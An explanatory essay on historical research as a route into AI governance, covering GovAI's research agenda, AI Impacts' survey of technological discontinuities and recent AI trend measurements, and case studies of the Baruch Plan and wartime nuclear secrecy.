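# Historical research as a career route into AI governance

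## What can history offer AI governance, and who has asked for it?

AI governance is the study and making of the laws, institutions, agreements and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), the research agenda of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes it from the neighbouring technical field of AI safety. Under this distinction, safety researchers study how to build AI systems, while governance researchers study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them.

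Some people who want to do governance work trained as historians, or think best by studying past cases closely. They face two easily confused questions: whether historical research is useful to AI governance, and whether becoming a historian is a good way into the field. The first doesn't imply the second, because much of the best-known historical work in AI governance came from people who were not historians.

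The case for using history is that people argue about AI by comparison anyway, and somebody should check those comparisons if they are going to influence decisions. RAND, a nonprofit American public policy research organisation, observed in 2024 that people were already using answers to the question of what AI is like to justify proposed models of governance.

History can inform the question of whether rival states can verify an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems, each would want to know that the other was complying. Dafoe listed quick, public and easy verification among the conditions that make cooperation more likely, and thought that AI looked worse than other fields on that count. States have faced this problem before with nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal to put those weapons under international control, failed,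 but later arms control efforts led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A researcher can compare what each side could observe and what each had to give up in the two cases. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* draws on the wider history of nonproliferation and argues that states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on and passed over the most foolproof ones. If that holds for AI, a designer of verification schemes should find out early what governments would accept.

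History can also inform how to set up a regulator, including whether it should write detailed rules or broad principles and how much power it should have before anything has gone wrong. Governments have made these choices about food, medicines, railways and electricity, and the results are on record. A researcher can follow one agency from its founding law through its first scandals and see which of its powers it used.

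A third question is how the public will react to a sudden advance, and Dafoe himself offered the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the launch was not very important. But within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy and created the research agency now called DARPA. The episode suggests that even a well-informed government can quickly lose control of how the public interprets an event, though a single case cannot show how often that happens.

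### Three kinds of historical work

Historical research for AI governance comes in three kinds, and they demand different skills.

The most quantitative kind of historical work is measuring long technological trends. Much of this has been done by AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace on questions about the future of AI. The researcher picks a measure, collects figures for it over decades, works out the usual rate of change and checks whether the present fits. Dafoe cited a 2017 example on how much computing a dollar buys. AI Impacts found that this amount had recently been doubling every three to five years, compared with about every 1.2 years over a 25-year span. A tenfold gain takes about 3.3 doublings, so computing would take ten to sixteen years to become ten times cheaper at the slower pace, rather than about four. That matters to a government wondering how soon many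 more actors could afford a dangerous system. AI Impacts' largest project of this kind was a search for sudden jumps in past technologies. An economic historian would recognise the method, but many other historians would want to know what the people behind the figures were trying to do, which a trend researcher can often leave out.

A historical case study examines one past episode closely to answer a question about how something came about or what made it succeed or fail. Grace's 2015 study of the physicist Leó Szilárd and the danger of nuclear weapons, for example, is subtitled a case study in risk mitigation. An academic historian might use the same letters and memoirs, but usually wants to explain the episode for its own sake and answers to other specialists in the period. A governance researcher picks the episode because somebody now faces a similar choice, and stops when the question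 has an answer. This approach saves time, but it also makes it easy to choose episodes that already seem to support the researcher's view.

The third kind compares institutions across several fields. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matches governance models to types of AI by how much harm each type could do and how hard it is to obtain. This is closer to political science than to history. To compare four institutions, the researcher has to take each out of its historical context, and a historian may object that the context was what made it work. RWTH Aachen warns against such "ahistorical juxtapositions" but still holds that there are lessons in nuclear history.

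Academic historians seldom set out to draw lessons for action. This was an obstacle for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which commissioned its own studies of the history of philanthropy because it could find little work that met its needs. The *History* index on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), lists one result, a 2019 literature review on the Pugwash Conferences. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control at these conferences.

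Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on AI safety since 2015, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its older historical studies carry the old name. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation changed its name mainly because it had begun to work with many donors, but outsiders still took it for an arm of Good Ventures. People also kept confusing it with better-known organisations.

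The tradition of "applied history" does aim to inform decisions, and RAND has tried it on AI. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The organisers gave them two scenarios of a flourishing world in 2045 and asked how society had got there, a technique known as backcasting. Participants also received three historical case studies: one on technologies that displaced workers, one on electricity and productivity, and one on the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The organisers hoped that history would ground speculation in what has really happened, and that seeing how unlike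 the present the past was would make a very different future easier to picture.

Lempert and colleagues thought the historical case studies had helped. But the workshop had no comparison group working without them, and most participants already had some tie to RAND or the Long Run Institute. The organisers recommended that future workshops formally test what the history adds. The exercise is decent evidence that people with policy experience will spend a day on historical material, but it is only weak evidence that they plan better afterwards.

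### What GovAI asked for in 2018

GovAI is a research organisation that also trains newcomers. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, reported in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025. When Dafoe published the agenda in August 2018, GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the field was small enough for one document to try to list most of its open questions.

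Dafoe explicitly asked for historical work. For research on what AI may become able to do, and when, he wanted expertise in "technology forecasting and the history of technology", along with economic modelling, statistics and several other subjects. For research on AI politics, he listed "historical case studies" alongside approaches such as mathematical theory, statistical analysis and scenario planning.

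Dafoe thought governments might one day close off AI research or bring it under state control, and asked what could be learned from attempts to do this with other technologies. When discussing the danger of an international race, he pointed to the nuclear arms race, patent races, and slower changes such as industrialisation, electrification and computerisation, and asked how each fails as an analogy.

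His most detailed request concerned international bodies that might prevent or end a race. He described four models, each stronger than the one before:

- an agency that sets safety standards
- a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization, which also checks compliance and authorises states to impose sanctions
- an institution able to enforce the rules by itself
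- an authority that holds the dangerous technology in its own hands, as some planners proposed for atomic energy in the 1940s

Dafoe wanted researchers to judge whether great powers would ever accept such things by studying the failure of the Baruch Plan and of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that preceded it, the success of the efforts behind the 1972 treaty, and past attempts to form new states.

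He mostly did not ask for historians. The only branch of history he listed as an expertise was the history of technology. For AI politics he named specialists in domestic politics, international relations and national security, "among other areas", and for the design of institutions he urged the field to learn from and recruit political scientists and political economists. In the agenda, history is mainly a source of cases for people with other training to use. A historian reading it in 2018 would still have found plenty of questions to work on.

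In a later journal article, Dafoe wrote that unambiguous successes in governing technology are historically rare. Dafoe also cautioned that lessons from nuclear technology, biotechnology or aviation might transfer poorly to AI, which involves different nations and private companies and much broader interests.

Others have asked for the same sort of material. Zwetsloot's (2018) syllabus on AI and international security, which Dafoe recommended, has sections on the history of arms control, case studies of races and technological analogies. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* gives newcomers to the field excerpts on nuclear arms control, environmental agreements and the military adoption of electricity. Some papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned jointly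 by Perry World House and RAND, discuss how the nuclear revolution relates to a race to build AI with broad, human-like abilities.

GovAI's own recent research uses history but seldom makes it the main subject. None of the six workstreams it lists for 2025 is historical. Its report on AI regulation in the United Kingdom traces how British policy developed before proposing a flexible, principles-based regulator, and its report on AI and bioterrorism uses historical case studies, expert judgement and forecasts as inputs to a risk model.

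### The career proposal of 2020

The idea of history as a career came from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their working lives. In June 2020 it published a list of promising careers outside its main recommendations, written by Arden Koehler for the team. One entry was to become a historian of large societal trends, turning points, progress or collapse. Koehler argued that a better understanding of long trends, and of breaks such as the industrial revolution, might show what could cause the next great shift, and that few scholars studied these things to inform decisions. AI governance was not the entry's focus.

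80,000 Hours based the proposal on fairly light research, asking six advisers for ideas and then spending a little time on each. It also warned that academic posts were scarce, that the humanities gave people few alternatives if they failed to get one, and that a doctorate in economics looked like a safer base for the same research.

Two weeks later a researcher in the effective altruism community took up the entry and asked what such a historian would study. Aird (2020), in *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate*, offered ten topics, with the caveat that he had almost no background in academic history, had been a researcher for about six months and had written the post fairly quickly. Several of the ten bear on AI:

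- **Efforts to regulate technology**, or to steer its development in some other way. This is the nearest to Dafoe's requests.
- **The spread of nuclear and other weapons**, and attempts to stop it.
- **Past predictions**, above all long-range ones and predictions of extinction. How often were people right? The answer affects how far anyone should trust a forecast about AI.
- **Growth and progress** of many kinds, economic and technological among them, for evidence on what is likely to happen and on whether anyone can change its speed or direction.
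- **Long-lived totalitarian regimes**, and how long they might have lasted in better conditions for them. Aird did not tie this to AI, but Dafoe had named AI-enabled totalitarianism as a source of catastrophic risk.

The rest of the list runs from the collapse of societies to the history of moral concern for outsiders.

Aird added that a person need not be a historian to do this work, a point he credited to another forum user, and need not be in academia either. This strengthens the case for the research but weakens the case for history as a career. He had noticed that people in the community without historical training would write short analyses, which others found interesting and perhaps based large decisions on, but which nobody followed up in more depth. That looks like a gap for trained historians to fill. But he also named a possible exception, AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps, which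 struck him as thorough although the people who did it had no background in history. He suspected, very tentatively and without having looked at it in detail, that it might be more useful for decisions than what most academic historians would have produced. He could not tell whether this counted for or against becoming a historian.

Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute, which had published long case studies of social movements, replied with nine more topics and guessed that social scientists would usually be better placed than historians to do the work. Harris, who had a first degree in history, also worried that the institute's studies had become so deep and rigorous that few people read them. He reckoned that any of the topics could take anywhere from about a month, at low rigour, to several lifetimes.

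People later wrote on such topics. The EA Forum index includes two 2022 posts, one on what early electricity regulation can teach AI governance and one on President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. It also lists a 2025 piece on the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model for governing advanced AI, and a February 2026 case study of the United Nations Charter. Forum voters rated a sceptical 2025 post, *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, more highly than any of those four.

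## What did AI Impacts find when it searched history for sudden jumps?

If AI systems improve steadily, governments can write rules as they go, but a leap far ahead of the trend could give whoever holds the new system a large advantage before anyone else has responded. AI Impacts wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that some of the outcomes people plan for, such as one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, arguably require such a leap. At the time, the group thought leaps worth more than ten years of ordinary progress were rare in technology, and it found the arguments that AI would be different unconvincing.

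Katja Grace and colleagues searched the historical record for sudden jumps in technological progress. They published the results in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which they began in February 2015 and added to until 2020. They reasoned that the frequency of jumps in other technologies gives a starting estimate of how likely a jump is in AI, which anyone can then adjust for the ways AI differs.

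### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. The researchers first collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, and offered bounties. Discover magazine reported that a strong example earned $50 to $500.

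They then chose something to measure. A better cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt. They favoured measures that people cared about and that had usable data. They ruled out measures that anyone could rig to produce a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street.

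The researchers then used an existing data series if there was one, and otherwise built one from whatever they could find online. They entered only what they were confident of, so they recorded "10 to 12" as 10. For each new point, they judged whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, and took the average rate between two earlier points.

For a straight line, the size of a jump is:

*jump in years = (new value − value expected at that date) ÷ yearly rise before the jump*

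AI Impacts measures a jump as the number of years the advance would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years since the last record. In its own example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the rate was 2 units a year. A new value of 800 is 200 units higher, which is worth 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because of that subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once does not count as having jumped.

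Many technologies grow by a steady percentage instead. The logarithm of such a measure rises in a straight line, so the same sum works on logarithms:

*jump in years = log(new value ÷ expected value) ÷ yearly rise in the log*

If a measure doubles every ten years and lands at eight times its expected value, it is three doublings ahead, or 30 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years a substantial discontinuity and a jump of more than a hundred years a large one. Where the earlier data were sparse or noisy, a new point could land far from the best-guess curve without being surprising. So as a last step, a researcher judged case by case whether the point clearly broke from a well-established trend, and called it "robust" if it did.

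### Ten large jumps

Grace announced the results on 13 April 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 in its opening and 38 in its closing summary. The project page and its copy on AI Impacts' wiki, last updated in March 2021, also give 38, so that is the final count.

In those trends the researchers found 63 events that caused a jump of ten years or more. Ten of them produced large robust discontinuities:

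| Event | Measure | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
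| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

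Another five events caused robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957), and the Burj Khalifa (2009). The remaining 48 were less certain, mostly because the earlier trend was unclear.

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though not that common. The average trend had about one per thousand years, but some trends go back to ancient times and most of the jumps came after 1800, so that figure is a poor guide to how often they occur in a modern technology.

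The Atlantic crossings suggest one way that jumps happen. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but none could compete for the crossing record until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When one did, the record improved all at once by what had been years of gradual gains in speed. Grace thought that someone watching the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the missile jump in the same way. For a government that wants warning, this is probably more useful than knowing how often jumps happen overall, since it suggests looking for fast-improving systems that can't yet do a task because they lack one ability.

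### Two cases up close

Nuclear weapons are the most commonly cited example. The measure is the weight of TNT needed to match a given weight of explosive. Over about a thousand years, this figure doubled twice, from around 0.5 to 2, then jumped to about 4,500 in 1945. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, or roughly 5,600 years at the earlier rate of 500 years each. AI Impacts used a fuller data series in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* and got about 7,000 years. A straight line, or an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years, so the jump doesn't depend on the choice of curve.

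Whether the first nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure, and it is unclear whether they improved explosive power per dollar at all. AI Impacts estimated that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project spread across the first nine bombs. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton, though that excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

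A historian would be wary of the sources behind these figures. The cost of the bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot, just before take-off, what it had cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The price of TNT comes from congressional hearings that AI Impacts dates to 1920, though its footnote cites a 1918 bill. These sources are good enough for a conclusion as loose as "roughly comparable", but not for a precise one.

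As Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, people who liken AI to nuclear weapons often have in mind the moment when a nuclear pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive. That change is unrelated to the leap in explosive power, which AI Impacts traced to the difference in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions.

Penicillin did not produce a sudden jump, although doctors generally credit it with the steep fall in syphilis in the 1940s. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) used a software tool to read American death rates off a published graph, and added later figures from a medical journal. The largest departure from trend was a drop worth five years of progress in about 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients.

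The researchers also checked cure rates, in case penicillin was a sudden improvement that hospitals were slow to adopt. A 1962 medical review reported that the older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of patients who completed it. But the course was toxic and took about a year, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them. Penicillin took about eight days. That was a huge gain, but arsenic drugs had replaced mercury only a generation earlier, so huge gains were already the trend.

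AI Impacts admitted that the early fall in deaths was strange and that it might be misunderstanding something. The only other cause it knew of was a national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938, which is probably where a historian of medicine would have started.

### How far the results carry over to AI

AI Impacts looked for technologies whose progress seemed abrupt, so 32% can't be the rate for technology in general. AI Impacts says this too and calls the figure a loose upper bound.

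Nuño Sempere, who had earlier worked on the same question independently, tried to avoid the problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged, mostly from reading the Wikipedia entries, that 12 of them had involved a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

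An AI Impacts researcher replied that even this might be too high. Some of the entries were whole fields, such as robotics, and a field with many technologies will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. In the original post, Sempere had already raised his estimate for AI itself from 10% to about 30%, and said he had not done so in a principled way. Even with the base rate, most of the answer still seems to depend on what a person believes about AI.

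The choice of measure is a bigger problem than selection. Sixteen of the trends tracked features of products, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three measures closest to overall value for money had no jumps, although Grace noted that they were also the hardest to measure. A feature can jump because somebody decided to pay for it. The German army, for example, wanted the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. It fired shells 25 miles up, but it was inaccurate and its payload was small.

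The size of a jump also depends on the assumed curve. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper, hyperbolic curve that British warships had been following.

AI Impacts also warned that its pages probably contain many minor errors and that some of its sources are unreliable. For example, the project page dates the printing press to 1492, about four decades late. Grace replied that the project was looking for very large effects, which small mistakes seldom change. She would not have been surprised if corrections changed the list of robust jumps by one or two entries, but she would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. This defence is clearly good for the nuclear case but weaker for the superconductor, which exceeded the threshold by only 40 years.

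A commenter on Sempere's post thought the exercise was close to useless. The commenter argued that with enough hindsight and enough variables, almost anything looks continuous to somebody, and that what matters is whether a change is sudden for the people who have to respond to it. The commenter's example was large ships, whose progress may have been smooth in European dockyards but not for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not been looking for continuity, and that he had counted wartime radar as a jump even though it went through several versions. The objection still applies to any method that relies only on measurements of a technology's progress, and historians are trained to raise objections of this kind.

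### Jumps and changes of pace in recent AI

The two AI trends in the investigation, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years. More recent measurements have also found jumps far smaller than that. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill, mostly of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

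A seven-month lead falls far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the trend that Epoch AI used began only in early 2025, so the model was ahead by about half the length of the entire record, and Anthropic considered that lead enough to keep the model from general release. A ten-year threshold is sensible for bridges but very odd for a field that moves this fast. When the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, another commenter on Sempere's post calculated that a secret $1 trillion project would have put its owner slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power, which AI Impacts would not have counted as a discontinuity.

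A jump also differs from a lasting change in the rate of progress, which may involve no single leap but keeps widening the gap from the old trend. After a jump, progress may return to its old pace from a higher starting point.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe what looks like a change of rate. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. In OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. Nine months at the new rate bring about as much improvement as five years at the old one, which puts progress about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. If the new rate lasted, that lead would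 pass ten years in late 2027, even if no single model made a sudden jump.

People disagree about whether it will last. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then got the benefits of two years of research at once. If so, some of the speed comes from catching up, an effect that AI Impacts subtracts elapsed years to remove.

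The choice of measure matters here too. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of "reasoning" models, but one index, based on coding tests that allow five attempts and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line. METR also rates models by how long a person would need for tasks the models complete half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

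Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in the rate of progress, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. The 1987 superconductor came 140 years ahead of trend, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. Faster progress is a less reliable sign of a jump. Land speed records went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164 when jet-propelled cars arrived, without any ten-year jump from the long-run trend.

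### What the work demanded

The mathematics is simple enough for someone comfortable with averages, percentages, logarithms and a spreadsheet, and the researchers didn't even use lines of best fit.

The team spent most of its effort finding figures and deciding whether to believe them. For cotton gins, it graded the claimed outputs by credibility. Two obscure gins from before Eli Whitney's of 1793 each look like a leap of over a thousand years of progress, which the team attributed to its own ignorance of earlier gins. Knowing what is missing from a record is a historian's skill, though the investigators were not trained historians. They worked mainly from encyclopedias, published datasets and journal articles, and did little that required an archive.

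Outsiders could take part in the search. AI Impacts put the task on a public list of research projects, where Sempere found it and took it up in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Grace credits it for its detailed work on ship size and the time it took to sail round the world.

The work also required leaving some questions unresolved. Grace tried to limit the time the team spent on oddities such as those in sixteenth-century cotton export records, but suspected that it had still spent too long on them.

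## What have case studies of past technologies and institutions contributed?

AI Impacts' figures show how fast past technologies advanced, but not how people responded. To study those responses, researchers have turned to individual episodes, above all the making of the atomic bomb. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe called for work on the Baruch Plan, and in 2021 he published a study of it with Waqar Zaidi, who had already written about proposals made between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control.

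### The Baruch Plan

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) asked whether powerful people would set aside their narrow interests when a new technology threatened everyone. They studied the years 1944 to 1951, when the United States built the first atomic bombs and then lost its monopoly to the Soviet Union. They worked mainly from historians' books and articles, with some government documents, and recommended Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* as the most reliable single account. A specialist in the period would probably find few new facts, but the arrangement is new. Each chapter opens with a lesson for people governing a powerful technology and then gives the evidence, so a busy reader can skip the history.

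The plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. His group thought inspections alone would never be enough, so they proposed a United Nations agency that would own all uranium mines, run every dangerous plant, and supply countries with fuel for peaceful reactors. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no side would hold all of them if the agreement broke down.

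President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it more hawkish. His version would have left mining and refining to private companies, abolished the Security Council veto on atomic matters and subjected violators to "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The Soviet Union would first have to accept a survey of its resources, and the United States would give up its bombs last. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, which required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

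Zaidi and Dafoe found it amazing how far the idea got. They credit fear of the bomb, the terrible war that had just ended and the prestige of the atomic scientists. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch gave up on control soon after the talks stalled, and Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the committee behind the original report partly to keep atomic policy away from Congress. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued for control just before he retired. From this, Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for officials close to leaving office to sponsor idealistic policies. The advice is appealing, but it rests only on Stimson and Byrnes and on guesses about their motives.

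The findings on verification are more useful. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted information on both before deciding whether to proceed. Any staged agreement has this problem, because someone has to reveal something first. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed where to bomb. People who design inspections of AI data centres will have to consider what else an inspector would learn there.

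Oppenheimer's group also relied on an unproven technical fix called denaturing. They hoped that mixing another isotope into reactor fuel would make the fuel useless for bombs, though they acknowledged in their report that a country could reverse this with enough effort. Other scientists attacked the idea soon after publication, and it never proved workable. This is a warning for anyone proposing an AI treaty that depends on a monitoring method nobody has built yet.

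Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and American and Soviet interests were already in conflict in Europe and Asia. They could imagine the plan succeeding only in a very different world, such as one in which the two sides had equal military power. They warn that this causal claim rests on a single case. One large shock might have changed the result, so they advise learning less from the outcome than from how people formed beliefs and reacted to news.

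They also acknowledge other limits. Historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Private companies build most AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. The bomb had destroyed two cities before the negotiations began, and the dangers of AI may not be as clear in advance. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling.

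Some of the lessons, such as that policymakers muddle through, are so general that an experienced official would hardly need them. The paper also contains minor errors, such as describing Truman considering a preventive strike after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of 1953, when he had left office that January, months before the test. These problems don't undermine the main argument.

### Did secrecy help?

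Three studies reach different conclusions about whether secrecy worked for the atomic bomb, which is relevant to deciding whether an AI company should publish its research.

Grace studied Leó Szilárd because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, wanted to check the claim that he had foreseen a dangerous technology years in advance and managed to reduce the risk. Grace read primary and secondary sources and interviewed experts. *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* opens with Grace asking Wellerstein, a scholar of government secrecy, how Szilárd's patent on the nuclear chain reaction was supposed to help, since patents usually make things more public.

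Leó Szilárd's patent on the nuclear chain reaction neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the army's attention, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). He had more success persuading physicists not to publish, but that effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, insisted on publishing a paper that then prompted several governments to start nuclear programmes. Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but it fell so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered. MIRI warned that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

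In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) was more doubtful that secrets can be kept. Szilárd stopped Enrico Fermi from publishing his finding that graphite would work in a reactor, and this probably left Germany dependent on heavy water, which the Allies could sabotage. But Soviet scientists published their own accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently didn't notice, so Fermi's silence may have changed nothing. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when leading physicists' names disappeared from the journals.

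Soviet spies did far more damage, obtaining 10,000 typewritten pages by one Soviet estimate. Historians often reckon that this saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Ord put the usual delay between a breakthrough and a leak at roughly two months to two years. He concluded that AI developers can't plan to leave safety work until just before a powerful system is finished, because rivals would be too close behind. The argument assumes that future spies will be as good. Ord conceded that no other country had such success, and that the Soviet Union could recruit from communist groups in the West.

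Zaidi and Dafoe studied how secrecy affects the government that practises it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to make a bomb. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled their side of the debate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Officials also thought the Soviet economy was too damaged for such a project, though a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman puts Soviet output in 1946 at about fourteen times the Manhattan Project's total cost. Even the American armed forces didn't know how many bombs their country had. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196, but at the end of that year the country owned about seven.

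Ord saw similar harm in the scientific work. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues checked the calculation and ruled it out, but wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their work. In 1954 American scientists got another calculation wrong, and a test bomb exploded with three times the force they expected.

The three studies' findings differ partly because they address different questions. Grace asked whether physicists' silence delayed a rival, Ord whether a secret project can protect its lead, and Zaidi and Dafoe whether secrecy leads to worse decisions. An AI company could gain a few months on a rival by holding back one result and still lose most of its secrets to spies.

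But Ord also contradicts Zaidi and Dafoe on matters of fact. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Ord considers the report of fairly little use to the Soviet Union, whose spies had already supplied most of the information. Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful and note that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies. Ord follows the historian Richard Rhodes, and Zaidi and Dafoe follow Michael Gordin. They also disagree about the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. In Ord's account, Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but Churchill blocked the idea. In Zaidi and Dafoe's, Bohr only thought he had made an impression, and Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk.

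GovAI published both studies, twenty months apart. A policy reader who reads only one gets one side of a dispute without knowing the other exists. Training in history would help here, since historians routinely weigh rival accounts of the same meeting.

### Historians working for a funder

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, hired historians to find out how past giving had worked. Its *History of Philanthropy* lists nine case studies it commissioned directly. Eight concern social policy, health or development, including the passage of the Affordable Care Act and the fall in the price of HIV drugs. The ninth, by Paul Rubinson, covers what philanthropists did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

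The historian Benjamin Soskis wrote four of the nine. One examined the Health Care for the Homeless Program, which philanthropists celebrated as a success, and Soskis found that the story was more complicated. A funder that copies a success needs to know whether the usual story about it is true, and MIRI checked on Szilárd for much the same reason. Open Philanthropy published Soskis's full list of sources and its own internal review alongside the study, so outsiders could judge how reliable the work was.

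A grant to the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, paid for more studies, including one by Rubinson on the Pugwash conferences. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy himself wrote a set of case studies on how fields grow in their early years, a practical question for Open Philanthropy because it was paying to build up the new field of AI safety. Soskis also reviewed historians' work on the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, and Bentley Allan did the same for the emergence of climate change as a problem for governments.

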